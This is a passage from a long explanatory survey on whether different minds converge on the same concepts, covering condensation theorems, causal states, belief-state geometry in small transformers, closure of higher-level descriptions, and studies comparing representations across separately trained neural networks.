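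The third model has a latent for the common shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and some noise for each point. A question about two points in the same cluster involves the shape, one group centre, one cluster centre and the noise for those two points, but nothing about the other three clusters. This model's scores are close to the minimum for most sets of points. To get low scores everywhere, a model has to attach each piece of information to exactly the points it influences, and those pieces then match the clusters and groups a person would see.

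Even these scores aren't perfect. One point gives a fair idea of where the centre of its cluster is, but says almost nothing about whether the cluster is round. Nearly all of the bits that encode the shape are therefore wasted when a question is about a single point. The waste is at most 1.58 bits, since there are only three shapes.

### When the scores are only nearly perfect

Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations, where some of the information in one of Alice's concepts may be in neighbouring concepts of Bob's. The theorem therefore lets you choose a somewhat larger bundle of Bob's latents, and bounds how much uncertainty about Alice's concept remains once you know that bundle. The bound weakens as Bob's latents depart from the independence condition. How useful the theorem is depends on whether a small bundle is enough.

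In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a class of cases called almost perfect condensations. These have a limited number of latents, which nearly satisfy the independence condition, and you can nearly work out each latent from any sufficiently large number of the givens it contributes to. This last requirement is much weaker than having to work out the latent from a single given. For example, you can't identify a bent coin from one flip, but you can from ten.

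If Alice and Bob both have almost perfect condensations, each of Alice's latents is nearly determined by a small set of Bob's, and vice versa. A one-to-one match also requires the latents within each condensation to contribute to clearly different sets of givens. If only Bob's latents meet this condition, Alice's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of Bob's. Eisenstat sketched these results without writing out the proofs, and presented an approximate uniqueness theorem of this kind in a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*.

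Eisenstat also asked how these conditions, which don't involve compression, relate to the scores. The split into R and D answers most of this. Low scores imply that you can nearly recover the latents and that they are nearly independent in the required way. The converse needs a stronger assumption, because the scores include small questions too. For example, if you flip a bent coin many times, the coin's identity can meet the weaker conditions even though every question about a single flip still takes 0.47 bits too many.

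### Natural latents inside a condensation

A natural latent is a single summary, and one summary may not be enough. Suppose three strings of ten random bits all have the same first two bits, strings 1 and 2 also have the same next three, and all the other bits are independent. A natural latent for the three strings could contain only the two bits common to all of them, because you have to be able to read it off string 3. Those two bits don't explain the three extra bits that strings 1 and 2 share, so the strings have no natural latent. They do have a perfect condensation, with two bits that contribute to all the strings, three that contribute to strings 1 and 2, and the rest contributing to one string each. Answering a question about strings 1 and 3 requires reading 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 18 bits, which is exactly their joint entropy.

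Gillen and Chiang show how to convert between natural latents and condensations. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, they let it contribute to every observable and store each observable separately underneath. The condensation has at most twice the natural latent's error. To get a natural latent from a condensation, they choose some of the observables and collect the latents that contribute to all of them. Together, these latents form a natural latent for the chosen observables if they contain nearly all the information those observables share. The condensation of the three strings therefore contains a five-bit natural latent for strings 1 and 2 and a two-bit one for strings 1 and 3.

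If the chosen observables have further structure among themselves, you can instead collect every latent that contributes to at least two of them. These latents still explain what the observables have in common, but you may need all but one of the observables to determine them. For the three strings, the collection contains five bits, which you can recover from any two strings but not from string 3 alone.

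The uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. A natural latent contributes to every observable, so there is no concept above it, and Alice's natural latent and Bob's must determine each other directly. Condensation extends this guarantee to many overlapping concepts at once, including the information private to each observable, which a natural latent leaves out. However, the lower-level concepts match only in the context of the concepts above them.

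### Who chooses the questions

The theorems require Alice and Bob to start with the same givens. Eisenstat avoided calling these "observables" because dividing observations into variables already requires concepts. Demski prefers to think of them as questions the agent cares about, and stresses in *Condensation and Relevance* that two agents need to agree only that the variables exist, not on their values. That is still a lot to assume. If nobody at a library's information desk ever asked about population dynamics, the clerk would have no reason to give differential equations a separate notebook, and would lack a concept that clerks elsewhere have.

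Which concepts are good also depends on how much of the data each question covers. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* tries out a version of the theory that replaces random variables with pieces of a computer program. In its example, the data are an image of two red squares on a black background. To produce one red pixel, the program needs its main part, a general description of red squares, and the details of that particular square, which is a lot of text for one pixel. Producing the whole square takes the same three pieces, and their combined length is close to the minimum for that task. So "red square" is a good concept for questions about regions of the image but a wasteful one for questions about single pixels.

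This version also handles very small pieces of information poorly. If 70% of the bits in a random string are ones, each bit carries only 0.88 bits of information on average, but a separate piece of program text can't be shorter than one bit. Knowing the 70% figure therefore saves space only if several bits are stored together, and answering a question about one of them then requires reading the text for the whole group. One remedy is to have the main program assign probabilities to the other pieces, and to score the pieces by those probabilities instead of by their length.

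Demski's most serious doubt is about the desk itself. In the table, the two self-contained books do worse than the notebooks only when a guest asks about both subjects. So the theory needs guests who ask several questions at once and a clerk who mechanically fetches everything with a matching tag. But you could treat two questions as one complicated question, and a clever clerk could use an index to decide what to fetch. The most efficient arrangement would then be a separate compressed answer to every possible request, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests penalising the use of shelf space to rule this out, but nobody has yet worked out what theory would result. Another gap is that the theory doesn't count the clerk's work, which would take computation in a real mind.

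### How often good condensations exist

Some data have no good condensation. If we toss two fair coins and set a third to show heads exactly when the first two match, any two of the three coins are independent. No latent other than a constant is therefore a function of each of them, and a perfect condensation would have to store the three separately. Answering a question about all three would then take 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two coins determine the third. Every way of storing the coins therefore uses too many bits for some question.

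Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation is a large collection of biased dice. Each observation might be the sum of two rolls, and each die contributes to many observations. The biases are the latents. Eisenstat calls this example artificial and would like better ones, but doubts that pictures will meet the conditions, with the colours of individual points as the givens and objects as the latents. One latent might describe the rough position and shape of a tree, and others its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, you can't work out the tree's shape without looking at the branches, so the two levels don't separate cleanly.

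A random walk, which moves up or down by one step at every tick, shows what agreement might look like without clean levels. Alice could summarise a long walk by recording where it was halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob could make the first cut at 40% instead. Both schemes satisfy the independence condition exactly, because once you know where the walk was at some moment, knowing its earlier path doesn't help you predict its later one. Alice's halfway point is not one of Bob's latents, but Eisenstat expects that a few of Bob's latents would usually determine it fairly well, so the two could translate between their descriptions without matching latents one to one. A magnet near its critical temperature is harder still, because its large regions contain smaller islands of the same shapes at every scale. Physicists summarise such magnets with averages over blocks,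 and Eisenstat leaves open whether the theorem implies anything about how two different ways of averaging are related.

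## Predicting a hidden process: causal states and what small transformers learn

The theorems about natural latents and condensation apply only once someone has divided the world into variables. An agent that receives symbols one at a time already has one such division, between past and future symbols. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young worked out what such an agent must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible, which began the field of computational mechanics.

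### Causal states

Crutchfield and Young grouped together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is a causal state. An agent that knows the current causal state can forget everything else about the past without predicting any worse.

A simple process emits a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always emits a 1, and after a 1 it is equally likely to emit either. There are 144 possible pasts of ten symbols, but only the last symbol affects what comes next, so the process has two causal states, "the last symbol was 1" and "the last symbol was 0". It enters the second state only from the first, with probability 1/2, so the second state is half as common, and their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

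The entropy of those probabilities is 0.918 bits, which is how much memory an optimal predictor needs on average. The next symbol is a fair coin toss two thirds of the time and certain otherwise, so each symbol adds 0.667 bits of new information on average. Crutchfield's retrospective, *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), treats the first quantity as the information a process stores and the second as the information it produces.

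An agent that remembered the last two symbols would predict equally well, but its memory would hold 1.585 bits, because the three possible pairs (01, 10 and 11) are equally common. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states are the unique smallest summary of the past that allows optimal prediction. The main step is to show that every optimal summary determines the causal state. If a summary had the same value for two pasts in different causal states, the agent would make the same forecast after both, and at least one forecast would be wrong.

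Despite the resemblance to the theorem about Alice and Bob, causal states usually aren't natural latents. A causal state mediates between past and future, and you can determine it from the past but often not from the future. In the example, the next symbol could be 1 in either state. Natural latents must be determinable from both sides because Bob might use the future itself as his latent. A predictor can't do that because it has access only to the past, so agreement is easier to guarantee.

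### Beliefs about a hidden state

In many processes, an observer who sees only the emitted symbols can never be certain of the hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used such a process with three hidden states, here called A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

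An observer who knows these rules starts by assigning each state a probability of 1/3. After the letter A, the probabilities of states A, B and C are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, the observer first allows for the chance that the state has moved, which gives 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11, and then weights each state by how likely it is to emit a B. The result is 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The same letters in the opposite order would give 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05.

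Each of these belief states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. If you plot the belief after every possible sequence of letters, the points form a fractal, because each letter's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next update squeezes the copies again. Different beliefs give different probabilities for future letters, so each belief is a separate causal state. An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish infinitely many belief states, even though three hidden states are enough to generate the data.

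### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next letter of this process. It had four layers and took at most ten letters as input. Its training data did not include the hidden states. At each position, the transformer holds a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. They ran every possible input through the network, recorded these numbers, and calculated the correct belief for each input. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the best-fitting map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities that make up the belief.

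The map recovered the fractal in fine detail. Its mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the recovered probabilities were typically off by 0.02 or less. The error was similar when Shai and colleagues fitted the map to a random fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so regression can't produce this fractal from arbitrary data. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

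This result is less surprising than the pictures suggest, because the next-letter probabilities determine the whole belief. For this process, the chance that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and likewise for B and C. Any network that gets these probabilities right must therefore have enough information to determine the belief. The experiment also shows that a linear map can recover it.

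A second process in the same paper is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and repeats. An observer who knows that the next symbol is the first random bit and one who knows it is the second both expect a fair coin toss, but they expect different things later on. The process has 36 belief states, and although many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol, the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (the share of the variation that a fit explains), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. However, Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

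A network trained only to predict the next symbol still benefits from keeping such distinctions, since they will affect its predictions a few symbols later. Shalizi and Crutchfield's results imply that a recurrent network, which carries one memory forward from step to step, must keep all of them to predict optimally. The implication is less direct for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols. A transformer also doesn't need to represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly without a linear representation.

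The regression also doesn't measure what else the 64 numbers contain, so it can show that a network keeps the distinctions that matter for prediction but not that the network discards all others.

### How attention approximates the update

Exact belief updating processes one symbol at a time, while a transformer's attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer updates beliefs despite this difference. Attention starts from the belief that each state has probability 1/3 and adds a separate correction for every symbol, with less weight on symbols further back.

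One version of the three-state process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15 and emits its current state's letter with probability 0.6. A letter's correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. After A and then B, adding the corrections gives beliefs of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, while the exact beliefs are 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. Halfway through the layer, the activations form a fractal that matches the sums. The rest of the layer transforms it into the fractal of exact beliefs.

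The theory also predicted when a transformer with only one attention head, the component that computes these weights, would do worse. If the hidden state usually moves at each step, a letter's correction has to alternate between positive and negative as the letter gets further back in the sequence, but a single head can't use negative weights. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head transformers did worse on such processes, and that adding a second head fixed the problem. This is stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because the theory describes how the network computes its beliefs and predicts where that method fails.

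The same group has applied this approach to in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability follows from ordinary training. If the training sequences come from many different sources, a good predictor has to use the context to infer which source a sequence came from.

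### Representations that people might not look for

The beliefs in these experiments are probabilities of hidden states that a person specified, but networks don't always learn beliefs of that kind. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a process that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate, although a single quantum bit can. The activations matched the states of the quantum bit, which lie in a disc instead of a triangle. This required no quantum hardware, because a few continuous numbers can hold a description that would otherwise need infinitely many hidden states. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned this geometry, which supports the idea that different predictors converge. Searching these networks for the probabilities of a few ordinary hidden states would not have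 revealed what they had learned.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer represented five hidden processes mostly separately, which is closer to how people divide the world. They ran the processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol with 432 possible values. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total, and lose no information as long as the processes remain independent given the symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, although nothing in the data marked the symbols as combinations. Larger networks with ample room for the joint belief gave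 similar results.

This is also the best evidence that a trained network keeps little besides what it needs for prediction, at least when the data contain nothing else.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are noise, so evidence that a symbol is genuine changes what that symbol implies about all five processes together. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore loses useful information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and only later expanded them to recover the lost accuracy. When there was little noise, they kept the lossy representation throughout training. So real networks can drop distinctions that matter for prediction, and which ones they drop depends on how they learn as well as on the data.

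### From toy processes to text

No one can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs for a language model's training data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead added a known hidden variable to generated text. Jerpelea nudged an existing language model's internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each word or word fragment the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these short documents.

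A linear map from the new model's activations to the correct beliefs had an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. But a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the result doesn't depend on having learned the ring. A model that recognises the eight kinds of nudge can identify the current one from the last few words.

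The ring was clearer in how the model arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of the previous state couldn't create a ring. The ring didn't appear in the most prominent dimensions of these averages, but Jerpelea found it by searching for the plane in which a circle fitted best. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation there. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the states, the true order fitted best, whereas in the control models it ranked near the middle.

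Evidence from existing language models is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for triangle-like arrangements in a model's activations. These can arise without any beliefs, for example when several features each cover a different range of contexts. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and a test in which the researcher changed the activations and observed the effect.

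### Levels that predict themselves

A predictor can track five hidden processes separately if each one evolves without regard to the others. Something similar can hold between levels of a single system. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare higher levels to software. The result of adding two numbers on a computer depends on the numbers and not on the electrons in its transistors. They define three ways in which a summary of a system can be self-contained:

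- A summary has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does.
- To test for causal closure, group microscopic pasts by what they imply about the summary's future, and then group the summary's own pasts in the same way. The summary has causal closure if the two sets of groups match one to one.
- A summary has computational closure if you can get its causal states by merging causal states of the microscopic system.

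Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the summary depends only on the system's current state, either one also implies computational closure. Causal closure is defined in terms of prediction, so it supports conclusions about interventions only if the microscopic description leaves nothing out.

One of their examples is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. In the simplest version, a random molecule moves to the other chamber at every step. If 30 molecules are on the left, they could be any of about 848 million sets of 30, but in every case the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 3/4 and rises to 31 with probability 1/4. The current count therefore predicts future counts as well as the full arrangement would, even though the count has only 41 possible values and the molecules have about a trillion arrangements. "More than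 half are on the left" is not closed, because its chance of staying true depends on the exact count. With 21 molecules on the left, it may become false at the next step, but with 30 it can't.

Computational closure alone is a weak condition. For example, suppose a system with four states moves from state 1 or 3 to either 1 or 2, and from state 2 or 4 to either 3 or 4, with equal probability. The summary records only whether the state is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). If the system starts in a random state, the summary looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so it has a single causal state. Any set of states can be merged into one, so the summary is computationally closed. Yet the full state determines whether the next one will be low or high.

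Informational closure has a weakness too, because pure noise satisfies it. Nothing predicts noise, so the microscopic details can't predict it any better than its own past does. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the causal states of different levels. Noise has only one causal state, so it counts as computationally trivial.

### Where closed levels come from

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) traces many closed levels to symmetry. If you swap two molecules in the gas, the probabilities of what happens next are the same apart from the swap. Rosas proves that whenever a system's dynamics respect a set of symmetries in this way, a summary that ignores the differences between symmetric states is informationally closed. Closed levels can also exist without such symmetries.

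The same symmetries simplify beliefs. Suppose an observer has a noisy detector for each of the 40 molecules. A full belief assigns a probability to each of the 2⁴⁰ arrangements, and Rosas estimates that a single update would take a supercomputer about two weeks. If the observer tracks only the count, using only the number of detectors that read "left", they need just 41 probabilities and can update them almost instantly. This belief is correct given that evidence, but it is less informative than the full one because the pattern of individual readings over time contains further evidence about the count.

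Closure greatly reduces the number of summaries worth considering, which helps to explain why different agents might choose the same ones, but it rarely leaves just one. If 20 of the molecules are red and 20 are blue, an observer can count each colour separately. That summary has 21 × 21 = 441 values and is also closed. An agent that cares about colour and one that doesn't can therefore use different closed summaries of the same gas.

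### Causal emergence

With closure, a higher-level state can predict its own future as well as the microscopic state can, but never better, because the microscopic state determines the higher-level one. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that a higher level can have more causal power than the parts beneath it, which they called causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is how much you would learn about a system's next state from knowing its current one, if you had set the current state at random with every possibility equally likely.

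In a system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and state 4 always leads to itself. The microscopic effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. By this measure, the higher level has more causal power.

The gain comes from setting the system's states with a different distribution at each level. Setting the two merged states with equal probability puts the system in state 4 half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when the four original states are equally likely. If you use the first distribution at both levels, the microscopic system also scores exactly 1 bit. In general, the higher level can't score more than the lower one when both use the same distribution.

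A defender can reply that each level has its own natural set of interventions, and that an experimenter who can only choose between the two merged states should treat them equally. But then the result depends on how finely the system is described. Suppose state 4 is really three states, among which the system moves at random. The six microscopic states now have an effective information of 1 bit, so the higher level loses its advantage even though it behaves exactly as before. Informational closure doesn't have this problem, because the current merged state perfectly predicts the next one under both descriptions.

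## Separately trained neural networks: how far their representations agree

Researchers can't check a network trained on photographs or ordinary text against known correct beliefs, but they can train several networks separately and compare them with each other. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training data should still organise the world in roughly the same way.

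### Measuring agreement

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Comparing two networks' lists entry by entry is pointless, since the lists may differ in length and the order of the entries is arbitrary. Researchers instead compare how the networks arrange the same set of inputs. Suppose two very simple networks each represent a picture by a single number:

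| | Oak | Pine | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each picture's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all pictures. With k = 1, both networks pair the oak with the pine, the cat with the dog and the car with the bus, so the overlap is 1. Two unrelated networks would average 0.2, because each picture has five possible neighbours.

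Kernel alignment compares the whole arrangement of pictures. For each network, you subtract the average (5.5 here) from every number, then multiply the results for each pair of pictures to get a table of similarities, called a kernel. The alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two tables match. The most common version, linear centred kernel alignment, gives these networks only 0.26, even though every picture has the same neighbours in both. The score is low because network A puts the animals between the trees and the vehicles, while network B puts the vehicles in the middle.

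### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the pictures and sentences that networks are trained on.

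One study compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak models differed from each other as well as from the strong ones. The study also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model gets the pictures and the language model gets the captions. The two models agree to the extent that captions that are close together in one belong to pictures that are close together in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models.

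The highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01 for 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Some of the gap comes from the captions, since more detailed ones raised the scores. Captions also leave out some of what a photograph shows, and abstract ideas such as a belief in free speech are hard to photograph.

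Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions among those that fit the data.

Huh and colleagues also prove that representations converge under idealised conditions. Their proof covers networks that learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together or were paired at random. A perfectly trained network of this kind gives two observations a similarity equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance, their similarity is 3 bits plus that constant. Suppose each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or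 a sentence. The pictures then occur together as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities. Real captions break this assumption, but colours come fairly close to it. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement of colours from text as from photographs, and it resembled the way people perceive them.

### Neighbours agree, distances mostly don't

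Raw similarity scores have two biases that favour large networks. First, kernel alignment rises with the number of dimensions in the representations, even if they are pure noise. Two independent sets of random vectors score about 0.5 if they have as many dimensions as there are inputs, and about 0.09 if they have a tenth as many. Second, reporting the best match among all pairs of layers favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs that could score high by chance. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

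Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both biases by shuffling the captions among the pictures. They recomputed the best score for each shuffle and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded a level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between linear kernel alignment and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears, which is a little strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45. They also conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are.

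*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper separates the two by connecting all the inputs in each network with the set of links that has the shortest total length, then counting the links the two networks share. In the toy example, each network needs five links, and three of them match. Real vision and language models agreed more on these links as they became more capable, even after the correction. But when the lengths of the links also had to match, the scores fell and the rise with capability flattened.

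Their global measure is partly local, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, all three links that match across the networks are nearest-neighbour links, and none of the links between groups match. The finding about distances doesn't have this problem.

Two networks can disagree about distances and still share the abstractions that the natural abstraction hypothesis describes, because two agents' natural latents only have to determine each other. For example, a network that stores temperature on a stretched scale can share the concept with one that stores it in degrees.

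A more serious difficulty for the platonic hypothesis, raised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that similar arrangements don't establish what a representation is about. Suppose one network tracks trees and another tracks large green things. If every tree in the test pictures is large and green, and nothing else is, both networks can give each picture the same nearest neighbours. Telling the networks apart requires a picture of something like a red maple, which is a tree but isn't green.

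### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations using only the shape of each arrangement, much as one could match two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar systems use to represent passages of text. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million embeddings from one model and a million embeddings of different passages from the other, so no passage is represented in both sets.

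Vec2vec trains a network to convert embeddings from either of two models into a shared representation and then into the other model's embedding space. It also trains a second network to distinguish these translations from genuine embeddings, and trains the first to make them harder to distinguish. This pushes the distribution of translations towards that of the genuine embeddings. The training also rewards translations that return to the original embedding when translated back and that preserve the similarities between passages.

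Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings came from the same passage. Between models built on different base networks, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair. Without translation, it did for almost none. Removing the training term that preserves similarities reduced the match rate from 91% to about zero for the one pair they tested.

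This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the method would fail if the two arrangements had little in common. It is compatible with the finding that distances disagree, because that finding came mainly from comparing language models with vision models. Vec2vec did much worse when one of the two models had also learned from images, with results from almost zero to 72%. It matched between 1% and 60% of medical records, which were unlike its training text, when the models had different base networks. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

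### Agreement produced by the training method

Networks could also agree because people train them in similar ways. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that this can happen in deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. The two networks can differ in width and depth and can receive differently transformed versions of the same data.

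Most of the best solutions for such networks have different internal representations. If you multiply one hidden feature by ten and divide the next layer's weights for it by ten, the output stays the same but the distances between inputs inside the network change. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, selects among these solutions. It adjusts the weights a little after each small random batch of data, and this randomness has nearly the same effect as a penalty on large gradients, which measure how sharply the error changes with the weights.

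Stretching a feature by a factor c divides the gradient for its incoming weights by c and multiplies the gradient for its outgoing weights by c. The penalty therefore has the form a/c² + bc², which has a single minimum at c⁴ = a/b. When Ziyin and Chuang apply this to all the features together, every layer of both networks has the same representation, up to rotation and overall scale. The transformation of the input data makes no difference.

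The proof requires that the penalty alone determine which of the equally accurate solutions training reaches. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, makes the representation depend on how the input was transformed. Infinitely small training steps remove the randomness, and the result then depends on the initial weights. Agreement also fails if the networks learn to predict differently transformed targets, if their inputs contain different information, if training gets stuck at a poorer solution, or if the shared solution is too sharp for the size of the training steps.

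The theorem has so many exceptions that it is a poor guide to how much real networks should agree. But Ziyin and Chuang point out that the agreement comes from a side effect of the training algorithm, which is not one of the three causes Huh and colleagues proposed. An agent that learned in another way might not have this side effect.

Network design also affects how similar representations appear. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training reduced the average kernel alignment between language models from 0.864 to 0.612. Untrained networks can't have learned anything about the world, so a high raw score may reflect little more than similar design.

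### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. The technology site The Decoder reported that when researchers examined its network using positions from about 100,000 human games, they found familiar concepts such as king safety and material advantage. The network learned the values of the pieces first, then quickly learned basic opening knowledge.

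AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by looking for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated lines of play it preferred from lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if another AI system could learn the concept from example positions and the concept contained information missing from human games.

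Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After they studied AlphaZero's moves, their scores on new positions were higher, rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. If each player had 12 or 16 positions per test, as the percentages suggest, the gains ranged from one position to five. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary in the 2025 version of the paper.

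The results suggest that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. They don't show how many such concepts AlphaZero has, because the search discarded any concept that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues also think that AlphaZero weighs concepts differently from people, so two players can share a concept and still disagree about when it matters.

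In a different chess network, human concepts were harder to detect in deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could detect concepts such as a well-placed knight with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was usually between 50% (chance) and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as alien, but layers near the output may simply drop information that no longer affects the choice of move. The most flexible of the three detection methods also did worst, probably because 1,500 labelled positions were too few to train it, so failing to detect a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

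### A shared world or shared human data

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that they support the natural abstraction hypothesis, arguing that the networks agree because they all learned from data that people selected. People decide what to photograph and how to caption it. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed around their own theories, so adding more kinds of data doesn't remove the human selection. Nearly all of the data also describes things at human scale, such as streets, animals and furniture, and a mind that dealt mainly with molecules or galaxies might divide the world up quite differently. Most of the networks also have similar designs and training methods, which could be another reason they agree.

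AlphaZero is the best counterexample, since it learned the concept of king safety without training on any human games. However, people supplied the rules, and a game with fixed rules and a clear winner leaves less room for different concepts than the physical world does. The researchers also tested for concepts that people had already named, which can reveal human concepts in the network but is a poor way to estimate what share of its concepts are human.

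A better reply is that much of the objection doesn't matter in practice. An engineer who wants a machine to protect trees needs it to share human concepts at human scale, and a machine that works among people will encounter the world at that scale. Agreement limited to that scale would still be useful. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that almost any mind would converge, and it provides little reassurance about systems that learn science beyond what people know.

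Existing comparisons can't settle the matter. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that networks trained on unrelated data don't align, but both sides would predict that. A better experiment would use a simulated world whose hidden variables the researchers know. One network could learn from echoes recorded by randomly placed microphones, and another from randomly placed heat sensors. Some pairs of networks would share a design and training algorithm, and others would share neither. Control networks would learn in a world with different objects and then be tested on the same recordings as the others. The networks could also act in the simulation, since *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

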